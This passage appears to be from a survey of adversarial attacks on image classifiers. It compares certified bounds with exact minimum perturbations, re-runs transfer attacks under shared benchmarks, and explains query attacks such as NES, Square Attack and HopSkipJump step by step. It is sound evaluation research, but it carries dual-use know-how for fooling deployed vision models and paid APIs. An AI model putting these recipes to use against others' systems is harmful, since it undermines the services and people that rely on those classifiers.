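Faster verifiers compute only a certified lower bound on the smallest perturbation, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. The true minimum may be much larger. An attack gives an upper bound, because the minimum can be no larger than the distance to any adversarial example the attack finds.

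*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports all three numbers for two tiny undefended MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. The numbers are average ℓ∞ distances over 100 images, each with a random target label.

| Network | Best certified lower bound | Exact minimum | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
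| Three layers | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |

On the two-layer network, the attack's perturbations are only 3.8% larger than the minimum. Someone who mistook the lower bound for the minimum would conclude that they were two and a half times larger than necessary. Tjeng and colleagues later ran their own verifier on the same two networks and also found that the best lower bounds were less than half the true ℓ∞ minimum.

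### Measured gaps on undefended networks

On the three-layer network of Weng and colleagues, the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations were 19% larger than the minimum. Carlini and colleagues found a smaller gap on an undefended network with three layers of 24 neurons, which labelled 97% of MNIST pictures correctly. They took ten pictures and aimed each at all nine wrong digits, making 90 runs. In the 38 runs that finished, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the smallest possible ones averaged 0.038. They reported an average improvement of 11.6% over the attack.

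Over all 90 runs the improvement was only 6%, but that figure is misleading because, where the verifier ran out of time, Carlini and colleagues used the best perturbation it had found, which may not be the minimum. The finished runs had unusually small perturbations, so the gap on the 52 unfinished runs could be quite different. Under ℓ1, only six of the 90 runs on the undefended network finished, too few to use.

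Marro and Lombardi (2023) report the most extensive measurements in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They used the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on six small architectures and about 2,250 images from each of two datasets, with untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. For each image, they took the best result from seven methods: FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, BB and random noise. They trained each architecture in three ways, but the table shows only the undefended versions.

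| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Pictures with a proved minimum | Pool's average excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 95.9% | 95.4% | 1.5% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 89.6% | 74.6% | 3.4% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 90.7% | 86.2% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 54.0% | 81.2% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 55.8% | 56.3% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 47.9% | 100% | 2.1% |

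The excess was also small in absolute terms. It was less than 1/255, the smallest change in pixel value that an ordinary image file can store, for at least 96.9% of pictures on each MNIST network and for all pictures on the CIFAR-10 networks. The pool did nearly as well with much faster settings, which gave excesses of 1.5% to 5.4%.

These averages leave out every picture for which the verifier did not prove a minimum. That excludes 44% of the pictures for CIFAR-10 B, and attacks may do worse on pictures that are hard for the verifier. No pictures are left out for CIFAR-10 C, and the excess there is still only 2.1%.

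Single attacks do worse than the pool. Marro and Lombardi give single-attack figures only as averages over all three kinds of training, so two thirds of the networks behind them are defended. These are the results with the slower settings:

| Attack | Excess on MNIST | Excess on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| I-FGSM | 11% | 20% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| BB | 19% | 509% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
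| FGSM | 44% | 32% |

DeepFool is the best of the six attacks on CIFAR-10 and second to last on MNIST. This is probably because DeepFool treats the network as linear, which works well when the nearest misclassified input is so close that few neurons turn on or off along the way.

The 509% for BB shows how misleading a baseline result can be. Marro and Lombardi spent about three months searching by hand for strong attack settings, yet with the faster settings BB's excess on CIFAR-10 was 51%. The settings meant to be stronger gave BB 25 times as many steps but a learning rate 100 times smaller, so it may have moved too slowly.

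### What a large claimed gain implies

If a pool of existing attacks already finds perturbations that average 1.4% to 4.5% above the minimum, no new attack can shrink that average by more than about 4% on these networks. A paper that reports perturbations 20% smaller than its baseline's must have used a baseline at least 25% above the minimum. FGSM is that far above it in both columns of the table above, and so is BB with poor settings on CIFAR-10, but a well-run pool is not.

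A paper's claim to find perturbations 5% or 10% smaller than those of one older attack is believable, since a single attack's perturbations are often that much larger than the smallest possible. The paper should also compare its attack with the best of several older ones. Marro and Lombardi published their adversarial examples and the proved minima as a dataset, UG100, so anyone who runs a new attack on the same networks can report how far its perturbations are from the optimum.

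The argument is about perturbation size and does not apply directly to success rates. If an attack always needs a perturbation 4% larger than the minimum, and a third of the pictures have minima between 97% and 100% of the budget, the attack will fail on all of that third. Tjeng and colleagues saw PGD fail in roughly this way on defended networks, where it missed more adversarial examples as the minimum approached the budget. On one network at a budget of 0.4, 49.0% of pictures were misclassified or had an adversarial example within the budget, but the figure measured with PGD was only 39.2%.

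On undefended networks, how close an attack comes to the smallest possible perturbation matters little at the usual budgets, where most strong attacks succeed on nearly every image. At the lower budgets where success rates differ, more images have a smallest adversarial perturbation close to the budget, so a small difference in the distances two attacks find can appear as a large difference in success rate.

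### Why the result does not extend to large models

The first obstacle is the amount of computation required. Marro and Lombardi used about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs, for networks with at most 80,000 parameters. VGG-16, an old ImageNet classifier, has 138 million parameters and about 13.6 million ReLUs. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs, but it was a defended network, and on average fewer than 2,000 of its ReLUs could switch between active and inactive.

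An exact solver that runs out of time may do worse than a local search. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (2024) compared Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, with a local search on an MNIST classifier with two layers of 500 neurons, allowing each an hour per image. It reports that in 5 of 50 cases the local search found an adversarial example and Gurobi did not.

An efficient method for finding the smallest perturbation for every network is unlikely to exist. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP, which is still an open question. Weng and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can even roughly approximate the minimum ℓ1 perturbation for every network unless P = NP.

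These proofs concern the worst case and use networks built to encode logic puzzles, so the problem could be easier for trained classifiers. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that slightly perturbing the weights does not eliminate the hard cases.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017, but they mostly solve a narrower problem than finding the smallest perturbation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which tools only have to determine whether a property holds for a fixed set of inputs. The tasks include VGG-16, with changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture. The competition's two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. *FocusBranch*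 (2026), a recent verifier for ℓ0 perturbations, proved robustness in 99.8% of its test cases when three pixels could change and in 86.6% when five could.

Certified lower bounds can be computed for somewhat larger networks, but they are too loose to show how close an attack comes to the smallest possible perturbation. For an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Weng and colleagues found a lower bound of 0.034, while the attack's perturbation was 0.129. With three layers, the figures were 0.024 and 0.148. The attack could be almost optimal in both cases, or its perturbations could be about four times too large for the first network and six times too large for the second.

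The small gaps may not persist as networks grow. In tests by Weng and colleagues, adding one layer of 20 neurons increased the Carlini–Wagner attack's perturbations from 4% above the minimum to 19% above it. But among Marro and Lombardi's networks, the one with the most parameters had one of the smallest gaps. Neither comparison included a network comparable to a modern ImageNet model.

An attack can score highly in AttackBench without coming close to the smallest possible perturbation, because all the attacks may have missed the same smaller ones. Carlini and colleagues found cases on their tiny networks where the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% below the attack's result, because the gradient had led the attack to a local minimum. Starting from random points nearby did not help much. Taking a small step towards the true minimum did, but an attacker would have to know where it was.

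## Transfer attacks re-run under common conditions

A transfer attacker gets no feedback from the victim model, so it cannot aim for the smallest perturbation that would fool that model. Because that minimum is not a useful standard for transfer attacks, researchers have to compare the attacks with one another. Several groups have re-run dozens of them under shared conditions. They agree that unequal test conditions have exaggerated many published gains, but their rankings sometimes conflict.

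### Why I-FGSM transfers poorly

I-FGSM almost always fools the model it was computed on but transfers worse than single-step FGSM. When Wang and colleagues computed attacks on ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other undefended networks, I-FGSM succeeded on 19.6% of images on average and FGSM on 28.5%.

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares the problem to training a classifier. A transfer attacker fits a picture to a surrogate and hopes that it works on new models, much as an engineer fits a model to training pictures and hopes that it works on new pictures. Either can overfit. Two networks trained on the same pictures share some weaknesses, but each also has its own quirks, and I-FGSM can exploit the surrogate's quirks further with every new gradient.

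Overfitting is only part of the explanation, because extra steps sometimes help. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, the adversarial examples fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the victim kept rising long afterwards. Whether more steps help depends on how the attack chooses its direction, and most of the remedies change that choice.

### The main remedies

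MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running total of earlier gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and dividing by the ℓ1 norm stops one large gradient from dominating. Suppose $\mu = 1$ and the scaled gradient for one colour value is 3, then −2, then 3. I-FGSM moves the value up, down and up again. MI-FGSM's total is 3, then 1, then 4, so it moves the value up each time. A variant called NI-FGSM computes the gradient at the point to which momentum would move the picture next, and another, PI-FGSM, also looks ahead but uses only the most recent gradient to find that point.

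Other attacks transform the picture before computing the gradient, and may average over $m$ transformed versions, called input copies:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J\big(T_i(x_t),\, y\big)$$

- DI resizes the picture at random and pads it to a fixed size.
- TI shifts the picture by a few pixels. A common shortcut is to blur the gradient of the unshifted picture instead.
- SI darkens the picture by multiplying its values by factors such as 1/2 and 1/4.
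- Admix adds a faint copy of a picture $x'$ from another class, so that $T(x) = x + \eta x'$ with a small $\eta$.

A perturbation that still works after these changes is less likely to depend on details that only the surrogate notices.

VMI-FGSM uses variance tuning, which compares the current gradient with gradients at $N$ nearby points $x_t + r_i$:

$$V(x_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t + r_i,\, y) - \nabla_x J(x_t, y)$$

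Variance tuning adds $V(x_t)$ to the current gradient before updating the momentum. In Wang and colleagues' formula, this cancels the current gradient and leaves the average gradient over $N$ noisy copies of the picture. Implementations usually reuse $V$ from the previous step, so the cancellation is only approximate. Variance tuning is therefore close to a transformed-input attack that uses random noise as the transformation.

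Another group of attacks changes the loss so that the attacker maximises a distance $d\big(f_l(x_t), f_l(x)\big)$ between the outputs of a middle layer $l$ for the altered and original pictures, rather than lowering the probability of the correct class. Different networks tend to have more in common in their middle layers than in their final ones. FIA and NAA, two attacks of this kind, concentrate on the features that matter most to the surrogate's decision.

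The attacker can also alter the surrogate. ResNet-50 consists of blocks that turn an input $z$ into $z + h(z)$, so each block's derivative is $1 + h'(z)$. The SGM attack multiplies $h'(z)$ by a factor below 1, so a larger share of the gradient flows through the direct connection that carries $z$. LinBP ignores some of the ReLUs when computing gradients. RFA replaces the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one.

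An attacker can also use an ensemble of surrogates, for instance by averaging their logits. In tests by Wang and colleagues, MI-FGSM fooled four vision transformers on an average of 22.8% of images when it used ResNet-50 alone, and on 54.4% when it used four convolutional networks with equal weights. Their figures for the four transformers hardly support their conclusion that methods with adaptive weights or extra control over the gradients outperform this plain ensemble. Of the four such methods they cite, SMER reached 55.3%, SVRE 54.2%, AdaEA 54.1% and CWA only 39.7%.

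### A ranking from one surrogate

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 attacks and tested most kinds under one protocol, with ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Their average for each attack covers 13 models (the surrogate, seven other undefended networks and five defences). Almost every attack fools the surrogate, which adds as much as 7.7 points to the average even though it doesn't measure transfer. The last column below therefore covers only the seven other undefended networks.

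| Attack | Printed average | Seven unseen undefended victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.5% |
| TI, with momentum | 38.8% | 31.1% |
| AI-FGTM | 36.3% | 31.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | 39.9% | 37.7% |
| DI, with momentum | 49.6% | 50.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 54.6% |
| PGN | 70.6% | 75.7% |
| FGSRA | 68.8% | 75.8% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 86.7% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 96.5% |

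The choice of average changes some conclusions. Adding TI to MI-FGSM raises the printed average by half a point but lowers success on the undefended victims by about 3 points. Among the gradient-based attacks, PGN is second to MEF by the printed average. On the undefended victims, FGSRA is ahead of PGN, but only by about 10 successes in 7,000 attempts, so the two are effectively tied.

Wang and colleagues give AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM as examples of newer attacks that fail to beat VMI-FGSM. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in the same table, ten do worse than it on the seven undefended victims.

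The comparison is uneven, however, because Li and colleagues put VMI-FGSM's variance tuning at 20 gradient computations per step, while AI-FGTM's update rule needs one. MI-FGSM also needs one, so it is a fairer baseline. AI-FGTM scores 2.8 points below MI-FGSM, which is stronger evidence against it than its 23-point deficit to VMI-FGSM. AdaMSI-FGM, which also changes only the momentum and the step size, beats MI-FGSM by 3.4 points and about equals NI-FGSM, at 37.6%. AdaMSI-FGM may be a modest improvement that looks like a failure when compared with an attack that needs much more computation.

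### Equal numbers of input copies

An attack that averages 20 gradients per step has an advantage over one that uses a single gradient, whatever transformation it applies. Zhao and colleagues found that SI, VT (variance tuning without momentum) and Admix use several copies of the input by default, but that earlier papers compared them directly with DI and TI, which used only one.

In an expanded version of the study, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), the same group varied the number of copies. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the results were:

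| Attack | Copies | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

VT appears to beat DI by about 3 points when each runs with its usual settings, but loses by about 8 points when both use 20 copies. DI dates from 2019 and is the oldest of the five attacks in this part of the study, and it beat the other four on every undefended victim when ResNet-50 was the surrogate. TI was less consistent, since VT beat it on Inception v3 by 67.1% to 63.0%.

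Zhao and colleagues attribute DI's success to more varied inputs. They measured how much each transformation changed the top-class logit. DI changed it by 0.23, TI by 0.0017, SI by 0.00039 and VT by less than 0.0001, while Admix lowered it by 0.035. Admix had the second-largest effect by size but transferred worst, so the explanation fits only if the direction of the change matters. They argue that the drop makes Admix unsuitable, because a useful transformation should not weaken the evidence for the correct class. Five attacks are too few to settle this.

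Zhao and colleagues also tested Admix without the SI scaling that the published version includes, because they tested each attack's core idea alone. Their result therefore shows that mixing in another picture is a weak transformation by itself, but it is less informative about the full attack.

The benchmarks may disagree about TI because they implement it differently. TI raised success in tests by Zhao and colleagues, who ran it on several shifted copies of each image, but lowered it in tests by Wang and colleagues, who describe the shortcut of blurring the gradient instead. Li and colleagues tried both methods and found that shifting the images worked better.

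DI has not been shown to beat the newest transformations, since the four attacks compared with it here date from 2021 or earlier. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, BSR reached 84.5% and L2T 85.5% on the seven unseen undefended victims, compared with 50.9% for DI, but the attacks used different numbers of copies. DEM is a better baseline because it resizes pictures much as DI does, but averages gradients over several copies resized by different factors. It reached 76.4% and beat nine of the 15 transformation attacks listed after it, so much of the apparent progress since DI may come from averaging more gradients. BSR and L2T lead DEM by 8 to 9 points, some of which may be a real benefit of their transformations.

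### Gains that depend on a weak starting point

TA-Bench, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests whether an improvement to transfer attacks still helps once an attacker has adopted the other known improvements. It uses each of ten undefended models in turn as the surrogate and attacks the other nine, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The victims classify all the original images correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus their accuracy on the attacked images.

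Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of optimisers and transformations. The best one they found used random noise, DI, TI, PI-FGSM's momentum and a step that randomly drops patches of the perturbation. Its average success rate was 57.6%, compared with 8.4% for I-FGSM. Because it used only one transformed copy per step, it needed no more gradients than I-FGSM.

With these transformations, the choice of momentum hardly mattered. PI-FGSM left the victims with 42.42% accuracy, NI-FGSM with 42.45% and MI-FGSM with 42.46%. That spread of 0.04 points compares with a 3.3-point gap between NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM on the seven unseen, undefended victims used by Wang and colleagues. A paper that tests a new kind of momentum only against MI-FGSM could report a real gain that disappears once an attacker adds standard transformations.

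Adding more transformations did not always help either. Adding SI to the best combination lowered the success rate by 0.7 points, and adding Admix lowered it by 1.7. Li and colleagues suggest that the combined transformations changed the image so much that it no longer resembled the surrogate's training data.

The same problem affects attacks that change the loss or the surrogate. The table gives each method's average success over nine victims with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, first when added to I-FGSM and then when added to the winning combination. DRA, LGV and MoreBayesian all retrain the surrogate. DRA changes how the surrogate responds to the data distribution, while LGV and MoreBayesian produce several related models.

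| Method | Added to I-FGSM | Added to the strong combination |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| SGM | 27.4% | 68.0% |
| NAA | 29.7% | 62.0% |
| FIA | 31.5% | 61.8% |
| LGV | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| MoreBayesian | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| DRA | 51.5% | 48.9% |
| RFA | 52.5% | 57.0% |

RFA raises success by 40 points when added to I-FGSM but lowers it by 7 when added to the strong combination. DRA raises it by 39 points in the first case and lowers it by 15 in the second. LGV and SGM add less to I-FGSM and even less to the strong combination, but they still raise success in both cases. An attacker who already has the strong combination would therefore choose almost the opposite methods from someone who reads only the left-hand column.

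Li and colleagues also tested whether three attacks, VT, IR and TAIG, succeed because of the ideas behind them. All three compute several gradients per step on altered pictures, and each comes with its own theory of why this works. For each attack, Li and colleagues built a plain baseline with the same alterations and the same number of gradients but without what the theory adds. Each baseline transferred better than the corresponding attack. For VT, this agrees with the formula above, which is little more than an average over noisy copies.

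### Equal steps, equal gradients or equal time

Most papers on transfer attacks give each attack the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues object that an attacker wants to know which attack succeeds most often in the time available, and has no reason to care about steps. They compared targeted attacks on DenseNet-201 twice, first giving each attack 100 steps and then giving each 30 minutes per batch of images.

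Comparing attacks after 30 minutes instead of after 100 steps reversed the order of two of them. MIDI-FGSM combines momentum with DI, and SMI-FGSM combines gradient information from different regions of the image. SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead after 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM runs almost twice as fast, so it completed about twice as many steps in 30 minutes and overtook SMI-FGSM. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, and it still finished sooner than Admix did with 40 steps.

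Zhao and colleagues found that the momentum attacks MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM reached their best untargeted results within about ten steps, after which their success could fall. Other kinds of attack took longer to converge. Momentum attacks therefore have an advantage in comparisons at ten steps but can fall behind attacks without momentum at 100.

Each way of making a comparison equal leaves something out:

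| Held equal | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Simple, and matches most published tables | Ignores that one step of VMI-FGSM may need about 20 times as many gradients as one step of MI-FGSM |
| Gradient computations | Does not depend on the hardware | Misses other work, such as running a style-transfer network on each copy |
| Time | Measures what the attacker pays for | Depends on the hardware and on how well someone wrote the code |

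The number of gradient computations is probably the best default measure for research, because another laboratory can reproduce it exactly. But the comparison should not dictate how each attack uses them. As with LI-Boost, the fair comparison for VMI-FGSM is with a version of MI-FGSM that uses its extra gradients on noisy copies of the picture rather than on extra steps. Time is the better measure when an attack does a lot of computation besides gradients. Unlike the gradient count, it also reflects the fact that a graphics processor can handle 20 copies in parallel but must take 20 steps one after another.

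The number of steps is also hard to choose because the attacker cannot see when success on the victim peaks. Suya and colleagues found that neither success nor loss on the surrogates was a reliable signal to stop. Against an adversarially trained victim, success peaked at around ten steps, while the loss on the surrogate kept improving until the end. Reporting each attack's peak success therefore relies on information that a real attacker would lack. Tuning on separate data reduces this problem. Li and colleagues tuned the loss and surrogate methods on 500 images outside the test set, then also attacked 15 models not used in the tuning.

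### Other surrogates and victims

A ranking of attacks based on transfer from ResNet-50 to a few similar networks may not hold for other networks. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested 12 attacks on 18 models. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers, spiking networks (whose neurons send pulses) and dynamic networks (which adapt their computation to each image). Attacks ran for 40 steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

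Several pairs of attacks ranked differently depending on the victim model. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP beat SGM on Inception v3, 55.6% to 42.5%, but SGM beat LinBP on the transformer ViT-B/16, 13.4% to 9.5%. Wang and colleagues later found a similar pattern, with LinBP ahead by 14.5 points on the convolutional VGG-16 and SGM ahead by 10.8 points on the transformer PiT. These two independent tests suggest that LinBP works better against convolutional models and that SGM is often better against transformers.

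The two benchmarks disagree about VMI-FGSM. It beat MI-FGSM by 20 points on average in Wang and colleagues' tests, but in Yu and colleagues' tests, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it did worse than MI-FGSM on 16 of 17 victims. Poor settings or faulty code may explain the second result. When ViT-B/16 was both surrogate and victim, VMI-FGSM fooled it on only 95.1% of pictures, while plain PGD and MI-FGSM fooled it on all of them. An attack with full access to an undefended model should not fail on 5% of pictures at this budget.

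NAA's ranking also varies between studies. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the victim, Zhao and colleagues report 85.0% for NAA and 69.8% for DI. Wang and colleagues report 38.2% for NAA and 57.1% for DI at the same budget. Zhao and colleagues chose NAA's layer after comparing several, and found that the choice matters a great deal. Differences in steps, momentum and model weights may also contribute. Neither result alone shows which attack is stronger.

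The way a benchmark counts successes can also create a lead. Yu and colleagues calculate success rates only over adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate, here ResNet-50. By this measure, IR has a success rate of 66.3% on VGG-16, against 62.0% for MI-FGSM. But IR fooled ResNet-50 on only 92.84% of pictures. As a share of all pictures, IR's examples fooled both models 61.6% of the time and MI-FGSM's 61.9%. IR's lead therefore disappears, unless enough of its examples that failed on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16.

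The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled three newer undefended victims on 6.2% of pictures. OPS, the strongest attack in the test, raised this to 71.9% with the same surrogate. PGD computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B transformer reached 78.3% on the same victims. If a new attack comes with a new surrogate, a fair comparison therefore also runs older attacks on that surrogate.

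Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, measured the effect of surrogate choice across 48 models. They took the direction of the perturbation from a surrogate and found the shortest distance along it that fooled the victim. They scored these distances on a scale where 0 matches a query attack that uses only predicted labels and 1 matches a white-box attack. The average score was below 0 with a randomly chosen surrogate and below 0.5 even with the best single surrogate for each victim. The test used only 100 images, but the spread between surrogates was large. This spread weakens any claim based on one surrogate, because the attack may simply suit that model.

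Fooling every model with a single perturbation is much harder. Yu and colleagues' best result was 5.56%, using DI with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best was 1.22%, using SGM. These figures are a reason for caution about claims that an attack transfers to "unseen models" in general, but most of the scores are too close to zero to rank the attacks well.

### Smaller perturbation budgets

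The usual budget of 16/255 may make transfer look easier than it is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* argues that such large changes can damage the picture enough to cause errors even if two models share no particular weakness. It proposes untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the main test, using only pictures that every model classifies correctly before the attack. A second test keeps the larger budget but counts an attack as successful only if the model gives a chosen wrong label, which general damage is unlikely to produce.

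The paper ran seven attacks from ResNet-50 on 500 pictures. The figures are averages over ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, all undefended.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
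| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

OPS leads by a wide margin in all three columns, as it did in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so there is good support for the claim that it transfers better from ResNet-50 than these rivals do. At the lower budget, however, its advantage over PGD falls from 66 points to 11.5.

The order below OPS is less certain. BFA ranks second and MEF fourth at 16/255, and they swap places at 4/255. But BFA leads MEF by only 30 successes in 1,500 attempts at the larger budget and trails by only 25 at the smaller one, and differences of this size could easily arise from the choice of pictures. Wang and colleagues used the same code library and a budget of 16/255, yet MEF beat BFA by about 6 points on their seven unseen undefended victims.

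The results only partly support the argument about image damage. Success falls sharply as the budget shrinks, but this would happen even if every success came from a shared weakness, because a smaller perturbation has less effect on any model. PGD's 6.2% success rate also shows that a perturbation of up to 16/255 does not by itself fool most of these victim models. A more direct check would be to add random noise of the same size and count the errors.

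A second test at a smaller budget is still useful because it shows whether an attack's lead depends on a large one. One example is GAPF, a generator network trained to produce a perturbation in one pass instead of following gradients for each picture. At 16/255, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Zhao and colleagues found that it fooled Inception v3 on 99.2% of pictures, more than any gradient-following attack in their tests, and a ViT on 72.5%, just behind RFA's 73.3%. At 8/255, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Li and colleagues measured 85.4% on Inception v3 but only 14.2% on ViT-B, where their strong combination reached 50.5%. The surrogates and the handling of the pictures also differed, so the budget may not explain the entire change.

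Very strict tests also make attacks hard to compare, because nearly every attempt fails. When attacks had to produce a chosen label within a budget of 4/255, OPS succeeded on 0.3% of pictures and the other six attacks on 0.0%. The paper treats that setting only as a stress test. Attacks are easier to tell apart at a budget such as 8/255, where strong ones succeed often but not always.

### Benchmark authors and their own attacks

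The people who run these benchmarks have also invented some of the attacks in them. The four people who wrote TA-Bench, Li and colleagues, also wrote the paper on MoreBayesian. Among the methods that retrain the surrogate, MoreBayesian ranks first when the methods are added to the strong combination and third, behind RFA and DRA, when they are added to I-FGSM. Li and colleagues recommend the first test, which their own method wins, for the sound reason that a serious attacker would use the stronger combination.

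Other results in TA-Bench are evidence against simple favouritism. Three of its four authors also invented LinBP, yet TA-Bench reports that adding LinBP to the strong combination cut average success from 47.0% to 9.9% with EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate.

Wang, who led the benchmark, also led the papers on VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM, SIA and BPA. None of these attacks comes first in its category. But the benchmark uses VMI-FGSM to show that newer gradient-based attacks have failed to improve on older ones, and VMI-FGSM has the advantage of computing many more gradients per step than some of the newer attacks. Readers can correct for this by instead comparing AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM with MI-FGSM, which a different group invented.

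## Query attacks re-run under common conditions

A query attacker sends trial pictures to the victim model and learns from each answer, which a transfer attacker cannot do. Given enough queries, many of these attacks fool an undefended model on almost every picture, so researchers mostly compare them by how many queries they need. Queries can also be expensive. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) noted that one commercial image service charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400.

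### Attacks that use scores

NES (natural evolution strategies), which Ilyas and colleagues adapted for this purpose, runs PGD with an estimated gradient. An attacker could measure the gradient one colour value at a time, but a 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 values, and two queries for each would come to about 300,000 queries for a single step. NES instead tests random directions that change all the values at once:

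$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(P(y \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x-\sigma u_i)\big)\,u_i$$

Here $P$ is the victim's score for the target class $y$, $u_i$ is a random direction and $\sigma$ is a small distance. Each direction takes two queries, one on either side of the current image $x$.

Suppose a picture has only two values, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the direction is (0.5, −1.2). If the score is 0.52 on one side and 0.48 on the other, the difference divided by $2\sigma$ is 0.2, so this direction contributes (0.1, −0.24) to the average. One direction gives a poor estimate, but averaging over many partly cancels the errors. The attack then moves each value by a fixed step according to the sign of the estimate, clips the result to the perturbation budget and repeats. Each direction takes two queries, so with 25 directions per estimate, 10,000 queries allow 200 steps. More directions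 would make each step more accurate but leave fewer steps.

Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on the undefended Inception v3 at ε = 0.05. When the model returned all its scores, NES succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the model returned only its top label and that label's score, a modified version succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the model returned only the top label, another version succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

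Square Attack uses scores without estimating a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a random search whose ℓ∞ version works like this:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour in each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, move all the values in the square to ε above or ε below their originals.
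3. Query the victim. If the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score has shrunk, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 × 224 picture, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide, and they shrink to 3 pixels over a run of 10,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because many classifiers begin with filters that process small square patches, and a square covers more complete patches than any other shape of the same area.

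They also tested the parts of the attack separately on an undefended ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels independently took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour within a square a single sign reduced it to 73. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the model for at least half of the pictures.

### Attacks that use only labels

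When the attacked classifier returns only a label, most small changes to a picture don't change the output. The label changes only at the decision boundary, so label-only attacks have to search there.

HopSkipJump (HSJA) follows the boundary. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, estimate the direction that leads most directly into the region of wrong labels:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

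Suppose the attacker starts at a point on the boundary and tries two directions, moving a small distance $\delta$ in each. The function $\phi$ is 1 if the resulting picture fools the classifier and −1 if it does not. The direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a wrong label and (−0.8, 0.6) gives the correct one, so the attacker adds the first, subtracts the second and halves the result to get an average of (0.7, 0.1). Far from the boundary, every trial would return the same label, and the average would be almost pure noise.

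The full attack has these steps:

1. Find a starting picture that already gets a wrong label. *Back in Black* (2021) describes adding random noise to the original until this happens.
2. Run a binary search on the line between this picture and the original to reach the boundary.
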